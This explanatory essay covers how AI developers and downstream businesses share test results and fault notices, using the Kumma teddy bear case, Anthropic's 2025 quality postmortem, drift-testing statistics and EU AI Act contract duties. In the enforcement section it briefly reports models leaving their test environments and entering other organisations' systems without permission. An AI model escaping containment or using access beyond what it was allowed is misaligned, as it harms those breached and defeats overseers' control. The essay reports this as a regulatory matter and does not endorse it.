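A toy that made the news in November 2025 shows what can happen when neither the model developer nor the company building on its model has all the relevant information. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross et al., 2025) describes tests of AI toys by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. One was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the owner chose another model. When the testers raised mature topics early in a conversation, it tended to give a little information and then change the subject. In longer conversations, lasting ten minutes to an hour, it discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up new ones itself. With GPT-4o, it also told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches.

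OpenAI had already warned in August 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation went on. A toymaker that read this warning would have known to test an hour-long chat. PIRG doesn't say whether FoloToy had seen it.

OpenAI could monitor traffic from the toy, but the toymaker knew that the user was likely to be a small child. That matters because the same conversation can be acceptable with an adult and unacceptable with a child. Before publication, OpenAI told PIRG that its rules required customers to keep minors safe, that it offered them tools for detecting harmful content, and that it monitored its services for violations. PIRG couldn't establish whether customers had to use the tools.

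Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children* reports that OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access after PIRG published its findings, and that FoloToy suspended sales of all its products and began a safety audit. The teddy bear, Kumma, later went back on sale, according to AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*. When PIRG tested it again a year later, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even when they were long, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The outside test seems to have led to a repair, but a retest of the finished toy can't show whether a new model or better filters made the difference.

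Kumma gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match when the testers had selected a model from Mistral, a French developer. Both Landymore and OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) mention this advice in connection with OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy, but neither mentions Mistral. An OpenAI engineer trying to trace that answer would have been looking in the wrong company's model. A customer reporting a fault should therefore name the model that produced it.

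Sometimes a developer can't tell whether a company uses its models. PIRG found explicit talk from a toy bunny made by Alilo. In Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, an OpenAI representative says that OpenAI has no direct relationship with Alilo, has seen no API activity from its domain, and is investigating whether it uses OpenAI's service. Even if Alilo's traffic reached OpenAI through another company, OpenAI would have had no contact at Alilo to warn.

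The bunny failed again in November 2026, and so did a toy panda from GoLabs. Daily Voice reports that both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations continued. OpenAI had described the same weakness 15 months earlier. The toymakers either hadn't received such warnings or hadn't managed to fix the problem.

OpenAI had good reason to suspend FoloToy, but doing so may make other customers less willing to report their own failures. The Frontier Model Forum says that exchanges between model developers similarly lose their value if participants expect to be penalized or sued for what they share. A developer that wants customers to report faults should say in advance how it will treat a customer who reports one and is working to fix it.

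### A month of degraded answers from Claude

In the toy case, the harm appeared in the customer's product, but faults can also begin on the developer's own servers without the developer noticing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes one such case in unusual detail. In August and September 2025, three overlapping bugs made some Claude models give worse answers.

The first bug, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version that could read much longer inputs. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work between servers, which unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Once one of a user's requests had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended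 to go there too, so some users had far more trouble than others.

The other two bugs began in late August. One was a faulty setting that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the answer. The other was a fault in the compiler, the software that translates code for the chip. It sometimes made the step that picks out the most likely next tokens return completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. An older workaround had been hiding this fault, and Anthropic removed the workaround because its engineers thought they had solved the underlying problem.

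Anthropic's own checks didn't catch these bugs. It ran benchmarks and safety tests and tried changes on small groups first, but Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the scores barely reflected the damage. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation in late August. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the increase with the routine change it had made that day. Its privacy controls also restricted engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Users helped Anthropic isolate the bugs by describing specific changes they noticed and giving examples of odd behaviour.

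Customers learned the details late. On 12 September, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of affected models on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025). It closed the incident and published its explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug began.

How much trouble customers had, and how long they waited for a fix, also depended on the host. Wrongly routed traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's cloud. The bug that produced stray characters and the compiler fault affected neither platform. When Anthropic published its account, the routing fix had reached Google's cloud but was still being rolled out to Bedrock.

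A company that screened 100,000 job applications a year with Sonnet 4, using it directly from Anthropic, would have sent about 274 a day. About two of those (0.8%) would have gone to the wrong servers, and the company couldn't have told which. Between 5 August and 4 September, when Anthropic first deployed the fix, the company would have scored about 8,200 applications. Rescoring them all would cost only about $125 at Claude Opus 5.5's current prices, but by mid-September some employers would already have filled the jobs.

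### Checking for changes that nobody announced

Researchers have looked for unannounced changes to models since the early days of ChatGPT. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions and found that its accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers had fallen from 84% to 51%. Repeating a fixed set of questions is still the simplest way for a customer to check for such changes.

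The screening company could keep 500 résumés with agreed answers and run them regularly with the same settings. Say the model reads 95% correctly in one run and 91% in a later one. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 500 + 0.91 × 0.09 / 500) ≈ 0.016

The fall of 0.04 is about 2.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, a little over 1% of the time.

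The runs aren't fully independent, because they use the same résumés and a model tends to fail on the same difficult ones. The company can measure the fall more precisely by counting the résumés whose result changed. If 24 went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, the net loss is 20 and its standard error is roughly the square root of the total number of changes, √28 ≈ 5.3, so the fall is 3.8 standard errors. If 42 had gone from right to wrong and 22 from wrong to right, the net loss would still be 20, but its standard error would be √64 = 8, and the fall would again be 2.5 standard errors. Running the set several times at the start, while the model is unchanged, therefore helps the company learn how many results flip by chance.

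A company that runs the check every day should also expect roughly two false alarms a year, because chance produces a fall of 2.5 standard errors or more in about 0.6% of comparisons. Rerunning the set straight away will expose most of these. On Opus 5.5, a run costs about $7.60, so a weekly check costs about $395 a year and a daily one about $2,800. The daily check would cost more than the screening itself, so a small company might run it weekly and add a run whenever complaints rise.

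Accuracy can stay the same while decisions change. If an update added three points to everyone's score, the model might read résumés as well as before, but in the earlier example of two groups with unequal spreads, the pass rate would rise from 15.9% to 21.2% in the first group and from 6.7% to 11.5% in the second. The company should therefore compare scores too, which is far more sensitive. If a résumé's change in score between runs has a standard deviation of 5 points, the average change over 500 résumés has a standard error of 0.22, so a one-point shift would be easy to detect.

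Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a more general way to check whether an API is serving the model it names. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, then measures how much the two sets differ. With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically caught altered models 77% of the time. The researchers applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. A difference isn't necessarily a decline, since a service may have compressed the model with little practical effect. For a closed model, the screening company has no trusted copy, but it can save a large set of answers when it first approves the model and compare later answers with them. If the API returns output probabilities, the company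 can track those instead, using fewer queries.

None of these checks would have caught Anthropic's first bug in its early weeks. The bug was sending 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, or about four of the 500 test requests. Even if the model had failed on all four, accuracy would have fallen by less than one percentage point, about half a standard error. Tests run at one time of day might also have missed the worst hours. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality tests continuously on the live servers its customers use. These tests are better suited to finding such a rare fault because Anthropic can test each group of servers separately.

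When a check finds a change, the company still has to work out whether the change was its own or the supplier's. Schnurr points out that some inputs to a product, such as a fine-tuned model, may stay the same for a long time, while a data source the product consults as it runs may change constantly. The company should keep a dated log of its own changes, including those to the résumé parser, and check it before blaming the supplier.

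### Version names and retirement dates

Where a supplier offers a choice, the company should request a fixed version of the model, not a general name that always leads to the newest one. This prevents the most obvious surprises, but it wouldn't have helped in August 2025, when the customers who got bad answers had requested Sonnet 4 by name. A version name identifies only the model, not the servers, filters and settings that also affect the answers.

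Developers also retire fixed versions. In 2025 Anthropic's policy was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model. That's probably enough time for a screening company that has its test résumés ready, but tight for one that has to collect them, run the fairness test, choose a new cut-off and tell its customers. A company with a fine-tuned model may also have to train a replacement, an option OpenAI's customers will lose in January 2027.

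Once a developer shuts down a hosted model, nobody outside the developer can run an old application through it again. Before the shutdown, a company that built on the model should therefore run any paired tests it might need to defend its past decisions.

### What developers report in public

Pratt and Tanjaya followed up their 2025 report with a broader review in April 2026, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). They drew on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how well 13 organisations publicly document what happens after release. The 13 include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI. According to Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, they divided four practices into 19 processes, or supporting activities. In the 2025 version, such processes included reporting usage by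 sector and publishing summaries of internal incident reports. These are the ratings for progress in 2025–2026:

| Practice | Leading organisations | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Share usage information | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Enable and share research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Share user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

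(The summary page gives both ratings for how well the rest share usage information.)

A few organisations are working out what to share and how, and others are slow to follow. The public now knows more about what people use AI for, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that documented incidents are increasing. Nobody can turn such a count into a rate without knowing how much people used AI and what share of failures they reported.

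The screening company has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Its supplier may say that nobody has reported a problem with hiring. That would be reassuring if 300 customers used the model for hiring and had an easy way to report problems, but it would mean very little if only two customers used it that way. Usage figures by sector would show how many customers there were, and Partnership on AI thinks developers that host their own models can collect these figures without compromising privacy.

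The review also found that developers put more effort into gathering feedback on security risks than on broader safety concerns, and often overlook wider harms in voluntary incident reports. A customer who has found a way to steal data may therefore get a quicker answer than one who has found that the model marks down applicants for career breaks. Pratt and Tanjaya had found in their 2025 report that developers disclosed little about what they do after receiving feedback.

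These ratings are broad judgements, and several of the companies rated helped to found Partnership on AI. They also concern what developers publish, and a business customer might hear much more in private. Partnership on AI says private sharing is growing.

### Where reports get stuck

Confidentiality limits what both sides can share about a failure. A company that screens résumés with a developer's model can't simply send the developer a rejected applicant's résumé, and the developer can't tell its other customers which company's product failed. The screening company can instead invent a résumé that triggers the same fault, then remove details one at a time until only those needed to trigger it are left. This takes some work, but the result contains nobody's personal data, and the developer can pass it on to other customers as a test.

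Model developers have a more formal arrangement among themselves. Under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, recipients may use shared information only for listed safety and security purposes, and the forum says the agreement led to concrete improvements in its first year. Only six companies take part so far: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A screening company benefits only indirectly, when one of the six fixes a model it uses.

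Incomplete logs are another obstacle. The screening company can record what it sent and what came back, but not which server handled the request, which was the key fact in August 2025. If the API returns an identifier with each answer, the company should save it so that the developer can find the matching record. It should also report problems quickly. Under Anthropic's current 30-day retention period for its Fable models, a customer who learned on 17 September about a fault that began on 5 August would find the earliest records gone. Companies whose products are built on agents may lack even their own records. *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, a report from Partnership on AI, finds that the software frameworks used to build agents don't consistently produce the records needed to monitor them.

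A useful report to the developer would include the model version, the host, the request's time and identifier, and the invented résumé. It would also include how often the fault appeared, for example in 7 of 20 attempts, because an engineer who tries to reproduce it once and sees a normal answer may close the case. The developer would also need to know how the error affected the applicant, which it can't work out from the text, and whether it may share the example.

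Even a good report can stall if each company thinks another should deal with it. Pratt and Tanjaya call this "finger-pointing" and attribute it to companies not having agreed who is responsible for what. A legal duty to report serious incidents to a regulator only partly solves the problem, because telling the regulator doesn't warn the developer's other customers.

Warnings also have to reach everyone who builds on a model, and any developer or company along the way can fail to pass them on. Wang and colleagues show how a model can become a problem after others have built on it. PLIP, the medical image model that may have learned from illegal pictures, also used data from Twitter, which later changed its rules on data use. It's unclear whether the makers of models built on PLIP now have to comply with the new rules. If enough developers published the unified model records that Wang and colleagues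 propose, software could alert everyone downstream of a flagged model, much as programmers already get automatic warnings about flaws in the software packages they use. This would work well for open models with published records. But a company that builds on a hosted model may keep its supplier secret, and then each company in the chain has to pass the warning on by hand.

The screening company should also record which model version scored each application and on what date. Then, when it receives notice of a fault between two dates, it can rescore the applications from that period and send each employer a list of the people who should have had an interview.

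## Putting the exchange into contracts and law

The screening company can ask its suppliers for test reports, fault notices and permission to test, but it can insist only on what a contract or law requires them to provide.

### What standard contracts offered

In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, the Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) compared the terms of use of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, was responding to an argument that the law need only regulate finished products. On that argument, companies under regulation would buy models only from developers that gave them enough information and guarantees. The institute looked for such guarantees and found these terms instead:

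| Term | Developers out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The customer accepts the service "as is", including faults nobody has noticed yet | 5 |
| The developer gives no warranty of quality, reliability or accuracy | 5 |
| The developer is not liable for most kinds of damage | 5 |
| The developer's liability stops at $200 or less, or at the price paid | 4 |
| The customer covers claims arising from its use of the model if it broke the terms | 4 |
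| The customer covers claims arising from its own content or data | 2 |
| The customer covers any claim arising from its use of the model | 1 |

(The institute's commentary puts the number with a liability cap at five, not four.)

The last three rows are *indemnities*, promises to pay for someone else's losses from a claim. Anthropic's was the broadest and applied even to customers who had followed its terms.

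A liability cap equal to the price paid is very low for a hiring tool. Screening 100,000 applications a year on Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $1,520 at current prices, so the company could recover at most that amount from the developer for a year of faulty scores, or about 1.5 cents per application.

None of these terms stops a developer from sharing information, but a customer who relies on an inaccurate test report may have no claim, because the developer has disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. If the screening company obtains a report, it should also ask for a contract term stating that the report is accurate for the named model version and that the general disclaimer doesn't apply to it.

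The comparison is three years old and covers standard terms, which a large customer may be able to change. The institute thought most downstream developers were too small to do so.

Business terms have improved for customers on copyright. In late 2023 OpenAI and Google promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over their models' output, and Anthropic's commercial terms did the same from January 2024. This doesn't help a company whose product turns away qualified applicants, because the applicants' complaint would be about discrimination. Developers may be more willing to cover copyright because they know what they trained on, whereas the risk of discrimination depends partly on cut-offs they never see. The screening company should check its current contract for the liability cap and any exceptions, and shouldn't assume that a clause headed "indemnity" covers its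 main risk.

### What EU law already requires of model developers

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that "intend to integrate" a model into their own systems. The screening company can therefore ask for the documentation before it buys.

Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the licence, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. The Model Documentation Form turns this list into fields.

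Article 53 also requires the documentation to give downstream developers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and to enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. This seems to require more than the items listed in Annex XII, which don't include error rates or test results. A company can hardly understand a model's limitations without that information. The screening company could therefore argue that a fully completed form still falls short of Article 53. Nobody seems to have tested this argument before a regulator or court, but it gives the company a legal basis for its follow-up questions.

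The developer can reply that the answer is a trade secret. Article 53 applies "without prejudice" to intellectual property and confidential business information, but doesn't specify what happens when a downstream developer needs a secret to comply. The transparency chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, reproduced in the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), obliges recipients of information from the form to keep it confidential, which weakens the objection somewhat. The screening company can weaken it further by offering to sign a non-disclosure agreement and asking for an error rate rather than the documents behind it.

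Developers of many free and open-source models don't have to supply this documentation, and developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Help for high-risk products under Article 25

The screening company also must meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example. Article 25 requires some suppliers to help, and the kind of help depends on what the company buys.

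If the company turns a finished general assistant into a hiring tool, Article 25(2) applies. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that brings. The assistant's maker is no longer responsible for that version, but it must supply the necessary information, reasonable technical access and other assistance. The maker can avoid having to help by clearly specifying beforehand that customers may not turn the assistant into a high-risk system.

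If the company builds its own product around someone else's model, as in the running example, Article 25(4) applies. The company and its supplier must make a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other assistance the company needs to comply fully with the Act.

The company's position therefore varies with how it obtained the model:

| How the company obtained the model | Documentation under Article 53 | Help under Article 25 |
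|---|---|---|
| Contract with the model developer | From the developer | Written agreement with the developer |
| Through a cloud host | Apparently still from the developer | Written agreement with the host; the developer's duty is open to dispute |
| As part of a general assistant | Mainly owed to the assistant's maker | From the assistant's maker, unless it excluded high-risk uses |
| Free download of an open model | Often exempt | Covered by the text, but there may be nobody to sign an agreement |

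Article 25(4) has no opt-out like the one in Article 25(2). Schnurr thinks suppliers should be able to opt out by excluding high-risk uses in their terms. A supplier couldn't rely on the exclusion if it had a contract concerning the high-risk product and had, for example, marketed its model for use in hiring. Schnurr also recommends limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract about the high-risk product with its maker.

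These limits would protect a small web service that does not know a hiring agent is consulting it. They would also let a model developer avoid the duty by selling through a cloud host. Large suppliers were among the companies that supported the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared. The recommendation also fits awkwardly with Article 25(4), which exempts suppliers of free and open-source components but expressly excludes general-purpose models from that exemption. The exclusion would have much less effect if only suppliers with direct contracts had duties, because many people who download an open model never deal with its developer.

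Until a regulator settles the question, the screening company should choose a supplier whose terms allow its model to be used for hiring. If the terms forbid that use, the company may lose both its claim to the supplier's help and its access to the model.

The protection of trade secrets also has an odd gap. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the paragraph on trade secrets covers only paragraph 2 and paragraph 3, which concerns manufacturers of regulated products such as medical devices. It omits paragraph 4, which is about suppliers. Schnurr points out that Recital 88, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, does protect suppliers' secrets. But a recital guides interpretation and creates no rule of its own, so the company and its supplier should state in their agreement which information is secret and who may see it.

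### What the 2026 amendments changed

In April 2026 MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional agreement to extend the duty to cooperate to developers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. The final law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the EU signed on 8 July 2026. The text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that both changes survived:

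| Provision | Original Act | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the first provider, Article 25(2) | Necessary information, reasonable technical access and other assistance | The same, and where relevant it must include technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing |
| Opt-out in Article 25(2) | Releases the first provider from handing over documentation | Also releases it from cooperating |
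| Suppliers under Article 25(4) | Those that supply an AI system, tools, services, components or processes | Adds those that supply an "AI model" |
| Fines, Article 99(4) | No mention of Article 25 | Covers breaches of Article 25(2) and 25(4) |

Adding "AI model" probably did more to clarify an existing duty than to create a new one. Schnurr, writing before the amendment became law, already counted models as components. The original text also excluded general-purpose models from its exemption for open-source suppliers, which would have been unnecessary if the paragraph hadn't covered them.

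The new list of help includes almost exactly what the screening company wants: known limitations, failure modes and access for testing. But the list is in Article 25(2), which covers companies that repurpose a finished AI system. For the screening company, Article 25(4) still leaves the details of the help to the written agreement. The company can cite the list in negotiations, since it would be strange for a company that repurposes an office assistant to get more help than one that builds a hiring tool from the start.

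The fines matter more. Article 99(4) caps them at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two, and the amendment extends this to somewhat larger firms. A model developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and a screening company with a turnover of €4 million up to €120,000.

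The screening company is at risk too because Article 25(4) obliges both sides to make the agreement. The law doesn't specify what a small company should do if its supplier refuses to sign. The company should at least keep its dated requests and the replies, so that it can show which side caused the delay.

Some suppliers may also escape the fines. The new provision applies to "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator covers developers, importers, distributors and users of AI systems. The developer of a general-purpose model clearly counts as a provider, but a firm that only labels data or hosts another company's model may be neither a provider nor an operator.

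### When the duty begins

The company can't yet rely on Article 25. That part of the Act takes effect on 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and other listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the company can rely only on Article 53 and its contracts.

If the company first sells its screening product in the EU before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules won't apply until the company significantly changes the product's design. This exemption also covers later sales of the same product to new customers. Products intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

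The exception may not last long for a product that runs on a hosted model. When the developer retires that model, the company has to switch to another, and a regulator might treat the switch as a significant change in design. Anthropic promised 60 days' notice in 2025, so the company could have as little as that to test the new model and arrange the supplier's help. The company would be safer negotiating the agreement while the old model is still running.

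### Writing the agreement

Suppliers can refuse requests that serve no specific legal duty, so it makes sense to organise the agreement around the company's duties. Schnurr's checklist already follows them, and the screening company could turn it into clauses such as these:

| The company's duty | What the agreement should secure |
|---|---|
| Manage risks (Article 9) | Intended and excluded uses, known failure modes, and the scope and results of relevant tests |
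| Check data for gaps and bias (Article 10) | Languages and regions in the training data, known gaps, and any results by group |
| Achieve suitable accuracy and security (Article 15) | Error rates with raw counts and methods, and permission to attack the product in tests |
| Keep logs (Articles 12 and 19) | What the supplier records, how long it keeps the records, and how to request one |
| Monitor the product after release (Article 72) | Notice before updates, a period with access to both versions, and prompt warning of faults |
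| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | A named contact, a short deadline for answers, and news of incidents in other products that use the model |

For the last row, Article 73 requires the screening company to report a serious incident to the authorities and investigate it. Schnurr notes that the article does not require suppliers to help, so any such duty has to come from Article 25(4). A serious incident can include a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory hiring tool could cause one.

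The company must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident. The Code of Practice gives developers 14 days to answer questions, which could leave the company one day to use the answer. The company can send the authorities an incomplete report first, but it should ask the developer for a much shorter deadline for answering questions about incidents, perhaps three working days.

The assistance has to reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which the Act does not define. Technical standards might eventually clarify its meaning, but they are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) page, updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the others are still in development. For now, the company could refer to practices developers already follow, such as publishing change logs.

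The Commission plans to issue guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain and separate ones on substantial modification, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. No draft of the value-chain guidelines seems to be public yet. The May 2026 draft that Duball describes in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* concerns which systems count as high-risk.

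Under Article 25, the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, may also recommend voluntary contract terms for suppliers and makers of high-risk systems, but it doesn't have to. Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes other non-binding clauses, from March 2025, for public bodies that buy AI systems. A city council could use them when buying the screening product, but they don't cover the screening company's purchase of a model.

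For that purchase, SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), a private template, may be a better starting point because it includes a clause on third-party suppliers to providers. It predates the 2026 amendments, so the company would have to add the new wording on AI models. Schnurr reports that downstream developers are already asking their suppliers about high-risk duties. A model developer that gets the same questions from many customers may prefer to write its own standard annex.

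### Complaints and enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their availability and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Downstream developers have their own complaints procedure under Article 89(2). The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains how to use it. The screening company fills in a form, explains why it counts as a downstream provider, gives its reasons for suspecting a breach and attaches any evidence it has. It can write in any official EU language and must identify itself, though the Commission promises to handle the complaint confidentially. The instructions give no deadline for a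 decision.

A good complaint would include the company's dated letter, the developer's reply or a note that none came, and, for each unanswered question, the duty the company needed the answer to meet. The developer will probably guess who complained, because few customers will have asked the same questions. That could deter a small company that depends on one supplier from complaining.

The channel covers only Articles 53 to 55, so the company can use it to complain that a developer has withheld the Annex XII documentation, but not that a supplier won't sign an agreement under Article 25(4). Once that article applies, the company will probably have to go to a national authority, since the AI Office generally supervises AI systems only when the same company or group made both the system and the model.

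National authorities may not all be ready. Only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. This figure comes from a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports what they contained, as described by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. The Commission asked about protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, the handling of outside safety recommendations, and monitoring after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Developers that don't reply can get a further request, and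 can be fined if they ignore that too.

Virkkunen didn't mention the documentation that downstream developers receive. But Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests show the AI Office expects developers to have their documentation ready. Answering some of the questions may also help customers indirectly, since a developer that has to explain how it monitors its models after release may get better at noticing faults.

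The case that has gone furthest is about security. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports that the AI Office was looking into both companies by October and that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reaches. According to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), the Commission could open formal investigations as early as December.

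The public record therefore contains no example of the Commission making a developer give a customer better documentation, so the screening company can't predict how the AI Office would judge a form that is complete but uninformative. The lack of examples isn't surprising after four months, and an office with limited staff has good reason to deal with break-ins first.

### Direct agreements or a chain

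Article 25(4) mentions agreements only between the maker of the high-risk product and its suppliers. Read literally, it would require the screening company to make separate agreements with the cloud host, the model developer and any further suppliers. Schnurr calls this a bilateral arrangement and contrasts it with a sequential one, in which each company has an agreement only with its direct suppliers and passes information along.

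A chain requires far fewer contracts. If 50 products each use the same 10 suppliers, direct agreements require 50 × 10 = 500 contracts. If everyone deals with a single intermediary, such as a cloud host, they need only 50 + 10 = 60. A chain can also work when the product's maker doesn't know who all the suppliers are. Schnurr prefers a chain for these reasons and finds some support in Recital 88, which refers to components that the provider has itself incorporated into its system.

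But every handover is a chance for information to get lost. In the hiring example, a warning from the model developer passes to the cloud host, then to the screening company, then to the employer. If it has a 90% chance of getting through each step, the chance that it reaches the employer is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%

A question from the employer that has to go up the chain and back takes six handovers and would be answered only 53% of the time. For 95% of warnings to arrive, each of the three steps would have to work more than 98% of the time. Delays also add up, so if each company takes three working days to pass on a warning, the employer hears of it after nine.

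Acknowledgements would solve much of this. Each recipient would confirm that a warning arrived, and the sender would try again if it heard nothing. If the second attempt also has a 90% chance of getting through, each step would work 99% of the time and the whole chain about 97%. The improvement would be smaller if the first attempt failed for a lasting reason, such as an inbox that nobody checks, so the sender should try a different contact the second time.

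A chain also needs contracts at every level. Article 25(4) barely addresses what the model developer owes the cloud host, so the host can pass on only what its own contract entitles it to receive. Before signing, the screening company should ask whether the host's contract with the model developer covers test results and fault notices. If it doesn't, the screening company has little reason to rely on the host's promise to supply them.

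Neither arrangement works for websites that an AI agent consults while running, because their owners won't have signed anything. The screening company can only limit which sites the agent may visit, or treat their contents as untrusted and test accordingly.

Saving 440 contracts matters mostly to the industry as a whole and to suppliers with many customers. The screening company has only a handful of suppliers and could manage a second agreement for the supplier that affects its scores most. Its best option is probably to send detailed questions through the cloud host under its existing contract and to register directly with the model developer for notices. Registering needs no negotiation because every customer on the same version gets the same notice.

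### Two American approaches

Colorado tried to make developers inform their customers through a 2024 law, SB 24-205, which covers AI that plays a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. As passed, the law requires the developer of such a system to give the companies that use it, called *deployers*, a description of its intended and inappropriate uses, summaries of the training data, and its known limitations, including risks of discrimination. The developer also has to explain how it tested the system for performance and discrimination before offering it. The EU's form for downstream developers does not include this information about testing.

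If a developer later discovers that its system has probably caused discrimination, or receives a credible report of this from a deployer, the law also requires it to tell the state's attorney general and all known deployers within 90 days. One customer's report can therefore lead to a warning for the others. The EU's Article 25 doesn't expressly require such warnings. But 90 days is a long time for a hiring tool, since one that screens 100,000 applications a year would handle almost 25,000 more before the deadline.

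In the running example, the duty would fall most clearly on the screening company, because it developed the hiring tool, and the employer would benefit. It is less clear that the developer of the underlying language model would owe the screening company anything, because a general model isn't made for hiring decisions. The law also protects trade secrets, and only the attorney general can enforce it. Colorado's legislature postponed the law's start date from February to June 2026 and has debated replacing it, so companies should check the text now in force before relying on these duties.

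The US health department's HTI-1 rule is more specific about what developers of health software have to disclose. The department certifies electronic record systems, and hospitals have financial reasons to use certified ones. From January 2025, a certified system that comes with a predictive tool, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, has to give users a plain-language description of the tool covering 31 items. These include the tool's purpose, the uses its developer warns against, the data behind it, how the developer addressed fairness, measures of performance, and the schedule for updates.

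This comes much closer to a usable test report than Annex XII does, and hospital staff can read it in the software they already use. It works because the department covers one industry and can name the facts that matter there. A similar list for hiring tools might include pass rates by group and the résumé layouts the developer tested. But the rule lets a developer mark certain items as unavailable, including the results of outside validation, so a complete description can still leave a hospital without independent evidence that the tool works.

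The certified system's maker also has to provide the description when it supplies a tool that another company built, so it needs a contract requiring that company to supply the facts, much as the screening company needs one with its model developer. In December 2025 the department proposed dropping the requirement for these descriptions. A hospital that relies on them should write the 31 items into its purchase contract, so that the seller must still provide them if the federal rule changes.

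## Whether sharing can replace rules for the final system

A contract or a law can get test results and fault notices to the screening company, but it doesn't make the company do anything with them. In the Brookings commentary, Engler wrote that helping downstream developers in this way "only really works if the final system is itself regulated". As examples of such regulation he gave the AI Act, then still a draft, and the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which called for it. He didn't spell out his reasons, but the argument probably runs like this:

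- Information prevents harm only if the downstream developer acts on it.
- Acting on it costs money and can delay a sale.
- The people a faulty product harms are often not the customers who pay for it, so the developer gains little by protecting them.
- Someone therefore has to require the final system to be safe.

### What happens when nobody requires action

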